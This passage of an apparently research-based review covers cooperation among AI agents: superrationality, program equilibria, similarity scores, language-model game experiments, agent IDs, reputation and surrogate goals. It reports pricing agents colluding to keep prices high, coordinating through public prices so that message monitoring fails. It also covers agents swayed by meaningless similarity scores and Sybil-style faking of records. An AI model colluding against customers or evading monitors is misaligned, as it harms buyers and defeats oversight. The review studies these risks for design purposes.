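The evidential argument also works for imperfect copies, but how similar they must be depends on what the other player does when it doesn't copy you. Suppose it makes the same choice as you with probability *q* and the opposite choice otherwise. You can then expect 8 + 8*q* points from contributing and 18 − 8*q* from keeping your points, so contributing is better if *q* is above 62.5%. Now suppose the other player copies you with probability *q* and otherwise keeps its points whatever you do. Contributing still gives you 8 + 8*q*, but keeping your points gives you only 10, so contributing is better if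 *q* is above 25%.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a way to cooperate that causal reasoners can accept too. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other before it acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

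If both players in the public goods game submit CliqueBot, they get 16 points each. If one switches to any other program, the opponent's CliqueBot keeps its points, and the player that switched gets at most 10. Neither has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, called a program equilibrium.

This requires the strong assumptions that each program can read the other's real code and that the players cannot change their programs afterwards. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also assumes either that every program finishes running or that any program that doesn't is assigned a default move, such as defecting.

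CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a version written in C++ and a version written in Python would defect against each other. Later designs look at what the other program does instead of how its code is written. One cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Another cooperates outright with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. When two programs of this second design meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one level cooperates outright and every level above it therefore cooperates too. If the probability is 10%, this takes ten levels on average.

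With more than two players, the number of simulations can grow out of control, because each program has to simulate several others, which each simulate several more. Transparency also permits bad outcomes, since two programs that always defect are in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

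Language models might make a looser version possible. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), strategies are written in ordinary language and a language model works out how they would treat each other. One strategy is to treat others as they would treat it, and another is based on what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The model recognises that both are cooperative, even though their texts differ.

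### A single number for similarity

Agents can rarely read each other's code, and a neural network can't easily take another network of its own size as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that agents can sometimes cooperate even if they see only a single number that measures how different their policies are.

In one of their examples, an agent that cooperates gives the other 3 points, and an agent that defects takes 1 point for itself. Two cooperators therefore get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. Each principal picks a threshold for its agent, and the agent cooperates only if the difference it observes is at or below that threshold. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random noise, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

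If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose one principal tries to exploit the other by lowering its threshold by a small amount *x*. Its agent now defects with probability 2*x*, because the threshold is lower and the observed difference is higher. But the other agent also sees a larger difference, and cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. The principal can expect

3(1 − *x*) + 2*x* = 3 − *x*

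The attempt leaves the agent with less than the 3 points it had before. By the same calculation, the agent would gain from lowering the threshold if cooperating gave the other agent less than 2 points.

Here, too, a causal reasoner can cooperate, because changing its policy changes the signal the other agent sees. The signal has to be credible and measure how the agents make the decision at hand. A certificate that both run on the same model would not be enough if one could have instructions to exploit the other.

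Cooperation is still only one of the equilibria. If both principals set their thresholds to zero or below, their agents always defect, and neither principal can do better by changing only its own choice. When Oesterheld and colleagues started with random policies and trained each to respond as well as possible to the other, the agents usually ended up defecting. Policies that had first learned to cooperate with copies and exploit random opponents reached partly cooperative equilibria.

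### Telling models that they face themselves

Language models aren't designed to follow any of these theories, so Long and Teplica tested what they do in practice. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, for games of 20 rounds. They instructed each model to prioritise the common good or its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. They also told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name.

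In the first two studies, the prompt gave a false name for the opponent. GPT-4o was still playing Sonnet 4 when the prompt said its opponent was GPT-4o. The results therefore show how models react to a belief about their opponent, but not how well real copies cooperate.

The second study reworded the prompts and no longer reminded models in every round who they were playing or asked for their reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told it was playing itself, in games where both players had the same kind of instruction.

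| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Selfish, first study | Selfish, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first study, all four models contributed less under the cooperative instruction and more under the selfish one. One passage in the paper says they contributed less under the selfish instruction too, but the paper's table and conclusions contradict this.

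Superrationality could explain the increase, since it gives a selfish player a reason to contribute, but it can't explain why models with the goal of helping the group contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have grown wary of their opponents. Sonnet 4 sometimes seemed suspicious of the prompt, and in one game it counted how many times it had received the same reminder about the rules and its opponent.

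Most of the effects shrank in the second study, and some changed direction. The researchers changed three things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Neither study named a different model as the opponent, so part of the effect may come from seeing any specific name.

Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model playing together under the reworded prompts. This time, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more under the cooperative instruction when it knew it was playing itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. Under the selfish instruction, Qwen3 contributed more, Llama 4 contributed less and Sonnet 4 showed no significant change. GPT-4o didn't change significantly under any instruction. An agent's belief that it faces itself can evidently change what it does, but these results don't let a designer reliably predict the direction.

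### Newer models and similarity scores

Experiments from 2026 test the reasoning behind superrationality more directly, though with different games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while the cooperator got nothing. The prompt stated, as a percentage, how similarly the two agents reasoned about the same strategic problem.

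Without a similarity score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. This is roughly what an agent reasoning evidentially would do. If a dissimilar opponent always defects, cooperating is worth 2*q* at similarity *q* and defecting is worth 1, so the agent should cooperate above 50%. If a dissimilar opponent does the opposite of the agent, the threshold is 75%. Both assumptions appeared in the models' written reasoning, but the first was much more common.

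The other models' results show why sameness is not enough to produce cooperation. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%, arguing that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is the dominant choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, but went back to defecting as the score approached 100%. Some of its answers at 80% used the evidential argument and others used the causal one.

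These differences could lead to losses when different models play each other. If a model that trusts high scores is given a high score for an opponent such as GPT-5.4 mini, it will cooperate and get nothing.

The models were also bad at judging whether a score meant anything. When the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, treated it as noise. Even these two sometimes cooperated when the coin tosses matched perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to other scores. Anyone who can supply a score could therefore persuade an agent to cooperate against its own interest.

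Real similarity scores varied greatly depending on the test used to calculate them. When Kundu and colleagues based similarity on how often models agreed in moral dilemmas, pairs of models earned an average of 1.73 points each, where each model gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. When similarity was based on agreement on a set of very hard exam questions, the average was 1.02. Models that judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations rated themselves highly similar even on the exam questions, where they often disagreed.

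Cooperation was also harder in a larger group. Under Kundu and colleagues' theory, players in a three-player public goods game should still contribute when their similarity is above 50%. But only Gemini 3 Flash contributed often when similarity was above 60%. DeepSeek and Gemma never did so more than 42% of the time, and Claude Haiku never contributed.

A shared model name seems to matter mainly as evidence about behaviour. Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy when the other agent's choices were correlated with their own. A designer who wants agents to cooperate because their choices are correlated has to convince them that they will decide alike, and a shared name is only one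 kind of evidence for that.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* told 13 models that their counterparts were running the same model. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the smaller open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best joint result. But the experiment didn't test the models without this information, so it doesn't show that knowing about the copy caused the cooperation.

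### Defecting at the same moment

Copies can also stop cooperating at the same time, as the agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma did. Their defection sharply lowered their total rewards, but Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't explain what triggered it.

In the public goods game, an agent that defects hopes to get 18 while the other still contributes. If its copy defects in the same round, both get 10. Agents that reason superrationally would foresee this and keep cooperating, but agents that merely resemble each other may not, because they can act alike without realising it.

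Cooperation might break down more slowly in a more varied group. If one agent defects while the others still cooperate, they can respond, for instance by threatening to stop cooperating with it. When all the agents defect in the same round, none are left to do this. Anthropic did not test a mixed group, so this is a guess. The simultaneous defection resembles the crowding in the server experiment, where identical agents also made the same mistake at once.

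### When copies cooperate against customers

Successful cooperation between copies harms others if the copies are supposed to compete. Anthropic's pricing agents had reason to keep prices high, and one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Monitoring private messages would not have stopped the collusion, because agents without a private channel coordinated through their public prices.

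*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested how much this depends on the agents being alike. Four simulated firms, each run by an agent, sold similar products for 200 rounds. Each agent saw everyone's past prices and could leave itself short notes, but couldn't send messages to the others. The prompt told each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention which models its rivals used. Each product cost its firm 1.00. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm would charge 1.33, while a monopolist owning all four would charge 2.05.

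Firms have a strong incentive to undercut each other in this market. When all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. A firm that drops its price to 1.50 raises its own profit to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08.

Lee used the cheapest models from four companies and measured collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Markets with four copies of the same model averaged 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 for DeepSeek's model. Markets of GPT-5 nano scored −0.15, but customers did not benefit, because the average price of 2.62 was above the monopoly price and drove many buyers away.

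Copies could coordinate easily because they started at the same price. Gemini firms opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude firms always opened at 2.50. Being alike sometimes hurt the sellers too. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the firms stayed at 3.00 and described this as a stable, cooperative result, though they earned less than half of what they would have in the Nash equilibrium.

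### Would mixing models reduce collusion?

Mixing models seems an obvious remedy because sellers that reason differently should find it harder to settle on a common price. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the unmixed markets for the same models. The last column shows the same comparison for prices, calculated from Lee's figures.

| Models in the market | Collusion when mixed | Collusion, unmixed average | Price when mixed | Price, unmixed average |
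|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing had no consistent effect on collusion. Across all markets, collusion averaged 0.31 with mixing and 0.40 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini tended to increase collusion because it started with the highest price and stopped cutting its price at a higher level than the other models did. Collusion fell most in the market with all four models, but that drop was no longer statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures.

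Mixing models looks somewhat better on price, because all seven mixed markets had a lower average price than the unmixed ones. The largest reductions came in markets with GPT, which charged more than a monopolist would when it faced only copies of itself. Mixing two of the other three models lowered the price by only 0.02 to 0.15. So mixing may protect customers from copies that overprice together, but do little to stop competent collusion.

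Other evidence suggests that using different models is a weak safeguard against collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) examined pairs of sellers that chose quantities instead of prices. Lee reports that pairs running on models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running on the same model.

Differences in goals and information seem to matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. A patient agent maximises profit over a long period, while a short-sighted one aims for immediate profit.

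| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |

A short-sighted agent has more reason to undercut and can't credibly threaten to punish a rival later. An agent that can't see its rival's past prices struggles to notice when the rival cheats. The difference in model size, by contrast, gave the two sellers convenient roles, with the larger model setting a price and the smaller one following it.

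Adding sellers also limited price increases once there were more than three. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. But adding sellers doesn't reliably prevent collusion either, because the four-firm Claude and Gemini markets came close to monopoly profits, and Anthropic saw collusion in experiments with three to eight agents.

A shared goal and shared information usually help a team, but in a market they make it easier for sellers to collude. Customers are safer when sellers have separate information and different time horizons.

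### Conventions that strangers don't share

Agents can also be alike in the conventions they have learned. This matters in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in the right order and can give each other only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect game scores 25 points. Because hints are scarce, good partners develop conventions, such as treating a hint about a card's colour as a request to play it.

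Agents that learn Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves play very well with those copies but very badly with other partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained several agents separately with the same algorithm. The agents scored about 24 points with their own copies but only about 2.5 with each other. They had the same design, goal and training method, and differed only in the conventions they had happened to learn.

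The researchers explain the problem with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent training with its own copy can settle on any of the nine better levers and always score 1. Two agents that trained separately, and each settled on one of those nine at random, will match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which even strangers can pick out because it is the only one with a different value.

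Other-play trains agents to find such solutions. It randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike, such as the levers or the colours in Hanabi, so an agent can't rely on arbitrary conventions about them. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* describes other-play as meant for cases where agents can't assume that they reason alike. Combined with an extra training task in which agents predict facts about their own cards, other-play raised the score between separately trained Hanabi agents to about 22 and barely lowered their scores with copies. Their average score with human partners rose from about 9 to about 16.

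A later method, off-belief learning (2021), trains agents to interpret a move as if the earlier moves had been made at random. Agents first take a hint to mean only what it literally reveals, then build further conventions on that meaning in a fixed order. Separately trained agents using this method scored nearly 24 together. They could understand each other without being copies because their training had led them to the same conventions.

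## Persistent identifiers, reputation and accountability

Agents that are neither copies of each other nor trained in the same conventions can still cooperate if they can look up how others have behaved. This requires recognising the agent they are dealing with, so several researchers propose giving agents lasting identifiers that others can check.

The argument starts from repeated games. In the job-queue game, each agent gets 3 points if both wait and 1 if both flood. If only one floods, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose now that after each round the two agents meet again with probability *d*. Each plays a strategy called a grim trigger, waiting until the other floods and then flooding in every later round.

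An agent that always waits can expect

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

An agent that floods gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Waiting is at least as good as flooding if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, which holds when *d* is at least one half. If the chance of meeting again is 80%, waiting is worth 15 points and flooding is worth 9.

The threat works only if an agent's partners can recognize it. An agent that can return under a new name to a partner that trusts strangers gets 5 points every round, for an expected total of 25. In a large market, two agents may never meet twice, but a public record can replace personal memory. The threat then depends on how likely an agent is to deal again with anyone who can read its record.

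### When a new name costs nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when anyone can change names freely. In its model, players meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction *a* of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

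If players cannot change their names, mild punishment is enough to keep everyone cooperating, apart from occasional mistakes. Each player defects for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates, even with newcomers.

If players can change names freely, one can defect and come back as a newcomer. To deter this, newcomers have to do worse than established players. In the equilibrium that Friedman and Resnick describe, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players that sometimes defect against them. Defecting gains a player 1 point, and a newcomer loses 2 points, compared with mutual cooperation, when an established player defects against it. If players rarely leave, established players therefore have to defect against newcomers about half the time to cancel the gain from defecting.

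These dues waste a share of the possible gains equal to

*a*/(2 − *a*)

This is about 5% if a tenth of the players leave each round and 14% if a quarter do, so the loss is larger where agents come and go quickly. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does substantially better when the population is large and players sometimes make mistakes. If everyone instead threatened to defect forever after a single defection, one mistake would end all cooperation.

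An entry fee is another way to make new names costly. But a fee high enough to deter rich players from taking new names can shut out poor ones.

When agents can take new names freely, one operator can also pose as many agents, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The operator can cheat under one name while keeping good records under the others. Where agents choose their partners, the operator's agents can also build up good records by trading with each other, without making the sacrifices expected of newcomers. A good record is then no longer evidence that an agent gave something up to earn trust.

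Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, argue that accountability usually fails online because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose giving each person one virtual persona, which they would get by attending a gathering in person. For AI agents, such a limit would have to apply to operators, since one person can start thousands of agents.

### What an agent's ID would contain

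The most detailed proposal comes from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*. They would give an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The ID has two parts, a unique identifier and information about the instance. They suggest starting with three items:

- a document describing the system and its known risks
- a database of past incidents involving the system
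- the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created

The model is an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the maintenance and incident history of one particular plane.

The deployer, the company that runs the system for users, would issue the ID. A digital signature can show who issued it and that nobody has altered it. Other agents and services also need proof that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it, or an attacker could attach someone else's ID to their own agent. These checks don't show that the information in the ID is correct.

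Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to set up several others that make scam phone calls. The phone company keeps the agents' IDs with its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent, and its deployer identifies the user. Although the ID points to an agent, it is the user and the deployer who can be held responsible. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might trace the calls through internet addresses without IDs, but more slowly, and that a scammer could choose a deployer that issues no IDs.

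*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan co-wrote, distinguishes an agent's ID from the link between the agent and a person or organisation legally responsible for it. That link need not be public. The paper also suggests that a service could use IDs to restrict one harmful agent without blocking the others. But attackers could steal IDs or use them to target a particular agent and its user.

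### Standards and laws in late 2026

Standards bodies took up agent identity in 2026, mainly to control what agents can access. In a February draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. The draft covered agents inside businesses and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, although reputation matters most among strangers. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

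In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that people often share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. Businesses can do much of this with existing standards. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, and OAuth lets a user grant limited access without handing over a password. For agents that serve consumers, the standards body FIDO was still in the early stages of work on credentials linked to users.

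In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines, not specific to agents, on protecting the digital tokens that grant access to online services. In October, it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026. Late that year, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was still discussing what an agent identifier should refer to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how the task force's working groups struggled with the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it.

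Governments had not gone much further. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for agents but said that federal agencies had no unified system for identifying them, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). In April, the review *AI Identity* (2026) found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts AI systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concluded that existing protocols and products don't close this gap either. Victims may therefore be able to use an ID to find out whose agent harmed them, but still not know who has to pay for the harm.

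### Do language models respond to reputation?

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents had instructions to value the group's welfare and others to look after themselves. In three scenarios, the agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and invested money with each other.

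After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1 and decided whether to keep it as a partner. Agents could also gossip about others. The researchers then removed parts of this system. The table shows how often agents cooperated, joined or completed an investment over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| What agents had | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
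|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made a large difference in all three scenarios, while gossip added little. But agents with reputations could also choose partners by reputation, and groups of cooperators cut off agents with low scores. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from agents behaving better to protect their reputations and how much came from cooperators finding each other. The agents also had fixed names, so they couldn't escape a bad score by starting again under a new one.

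Reputation did much less to sustain cooperation in Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026), which compared several ways of sustaining it in four games. The researchers told six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points, and collected more than 50,000 decisions. Each round of the repeated games had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. The last column shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

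| Arrangement | How it works | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Reputation with extended history | Agents change partners each round and see the partner's record and the records of those it met | 23% |
| Reputation | Agents change partners each round and see the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repetition | Agents keep the same partner | 59% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party with a published plan move for them | 70% |
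| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% |

The margins of error for the two kinds of reputation overlap widely, so the extra history may not have been harmful, but it clearly didn't produce the cooperation that theory allows. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, and the 80% chance of another round in their games was more than enough for this. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't show which one agents will reach.

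The models punished bad behaviour, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Friedman and Resnick's dues require the opposite, and if agents could change names, this pattern would make a new name more valuable than one with a record of cooperation. However, agents seem to have lacked records only in the first round, so the difference may reflect a decline in cooperation over time.

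Ren and colleagues let agents leave bad partners, while Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random. That may explain much of the gap between their results, though the models and instructions also differed.

The two most effective mechanisms in CoopEval, mediation and contracts, didn't need persistent identifiers because software carried out the mediator's plan and the contract's payments. Outside an experiment, someone has to enforce payment, so the side that is owed needs to know who is responsible for the other agent. Agents in CoopEval also voted on which mediator or contract to use, and an operator posing as many agents could win such a vote.

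### What the record should follow

Anyone who controls an agent can copy it, update its model or give it a new job within seconds, so a designer has to decide what a record belongs to.

| The record follows | What it is good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Finding faults that every copy shares | Copies with different instructions behave differently but share the blame |
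| An instance | Tracing one incident | An operator can end it and start another at almost no cost |
| A deployment, meaning a model with a certain prompt, tools and permissions | Predicting how an agent will behave | An operator can change the prompt and keep the name |
| The principal | Making someone pay or change the agent | It reveals little about which agent is faulty |

Punishment deters only if it falls on someone who will still be around and can change what the agent does. An instance that is about to end has almost no chance of another round, so the grim trigger gives it little reason to cooperate, but its principal will probably need the same services again. Penalties should therefore fall on the principal, while records of the instance and the deployment help to find the fault.

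Chan and colleagues suggest rules for some difficult cases. If a user reloads a saved session, it keeps its ID, because its past still affects its behaviour. If a session splits into two branches, each gets a new ID with a link to the original. If someone trains a model further, it gets a new system identifier linked to the old one. These links stop an operator from erasing a bad record by making a small change, but a user can evade them by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

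The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to the signature of its current code and model, so that a system can quickly isolate an agent if someone has tampered with it. Used alone, this would give an agent a clean record after every update. But a short-lived identity can still point to a lasting record of the principal.

Copies that share a name can also make cheating profitable, even if the name is permanent. Suppose an operator normally plays one game a round, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an 80% chance of another round. With a good name, the operator earns 2 more points per round than with a ruined one. Over an expected four further rounds, the good name is worth 8 points. If the operator sends out five copies under that name, and each cheats a different partner before the record updates, each copy gains 2 points. The total gain is 10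 points, which is more than the name was worth. A scheme that lets agents share a name would have to limit how much they can do before others see the results.

### Privacy, false records and newcomers

A lasting identifier can reveal a lot about an agent's user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the airline and other services see the same identifier, someone could combine the records those services hold. Chan and colleagues add that even the times of an agent's activities might identify its user, and that a government could force a deployer to reveal the user's name.

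Records can also be wrong. If an attacker copies an ID or takes over an agent, an innocent user may get the blame and lack the expertise to prove that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. Records can also be too favorable. In Ren and colleagues' energy-saving scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay users apparently hesitated to leave negative feedback for fear of getting it in return.

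Services that trust only agents with long records favor established companies over newcomers, and people who run agents on their own computers may have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on their requests, and reserve strict requirements for cases such as large financial transactions.

### Lasting names that reveal less

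An agent can have a lasting name without revealing its principal. Friedman and Resnick propose that a trusted intermediary give each person a single, irreplaceable pseudonym for each "arena", such as one market or a set of related forums. Players then refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses a replaceable name. This restores full cooperation, except for mistakes, without requiring dues or entry fees.

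Cryptography can prevent even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to an envelope lined with carbon paper. A person seals a new pseudonym inside and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the pseudonym. The person then has a certified pseudonym that nobody can trace to them, as long as they wait a while before using it.

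For AI agents, each principal could have one such pseudonym per market and use it for all its agents there. Using a different name in each market would address much of Flanagan's concern. But if nobody can trace the pseudonym, the principal risks only its future business. If an agent does more damage than that business is worth, the victim needs a way to find the principal. A private record linking the pseudonym to a legally responsible person, which a court could order disclosed, would provide this, though the principal would lose some anonymity.

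The advice to hide labels from agents concerns labels that many agents share, so it does not rule out lasting identifiers for individual agents. Individual names alone did not split the agents in the voting games, and stronger models in the point-sharing experiments gave more weight to an individual's past behaviour than to its group label. Both results suggest that agents can keep track of individuals without forming factions.

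The evidence for this separation is incomplete. The names in the voting games were not linked to any record of past behaviour, and the histories in the point-sharing test were invented. A direct test would have the same groups work together for many rounds with individual records, family labels, both or neither. Without such a test, it is unclear whether records would weaken factions or lead agents to form new ones, such as by dividing into high and low scorers.

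A carelessly designed ID could also bring group labels back. Chan and colleagues' example format begins with a system identifier shared by every instance of a system. Agents that see the whole ID would know which of their peers run on the same system, although an orchestrator could show them only the part unique to each instance.

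## Surrogate goals against threats

An agent may face threats even when it knows exactly whom it is dealing with. One proposal is for the designer to give the agent a surrogate goal, something its principal doesn't otherwise care about, in the hope that threats will target this goal instead of the principal's real interests.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere unless she pays him. If she refuses and he makes it, she survives. People can't easily change what they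 care about, but a designer might be able to build such a goal into an AI system.

### The same disputes with less damage

Suppose a threatener demands 5 units from Ana's agent and threatens to do Ana 10 units of damage. The agent gives in four times out of five. The rest of the time, bargaining fails and the threatener carries out the threat. Ana's expected loss from each threat is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 + 2 = 6

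Now suppose Ana has made her agent care just as much about stopping the threatener from burning some of its own money. The threatener threatens to do that instead, and the bargaining otherwise goes as before. Ana's expected loss is

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

The surrogate goal removes the 2 units of expected damage, but Ana still loses 4 units in concessions, and bargaining still fails one time in five. Baumann says that surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from gaining resources. A common ranking of tasks, like the one in the merge queue, can settle a dispute before it does any harm, whereas a surrogate goal leaves the conflict of interest in place and makes failed bargaining less destructive.

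### A desert and two armies

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalize this idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They define a safe Pareto improvement as a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original game. The principals therefore don't need to predict how the agents would have played.

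In their central example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each sends a representative, who decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. The first number in each cell is the first country's payoff.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
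| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country is better off with an army, whatever the other country does. Both will therefore raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, they go to war and each get a payoff of −3.

The countries could instead instruct their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3. Without armies, a clash is actually worth 1 to each country.

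| What the representatives do | Real payoffs with armies | Scores under the new instructions | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The scores in the third column match the payoffs in the second, so the representatives face the same choice as before and should choose the same way. The real payoffs are never lower than they were with armies, and they are higher when both sides demand the desert.

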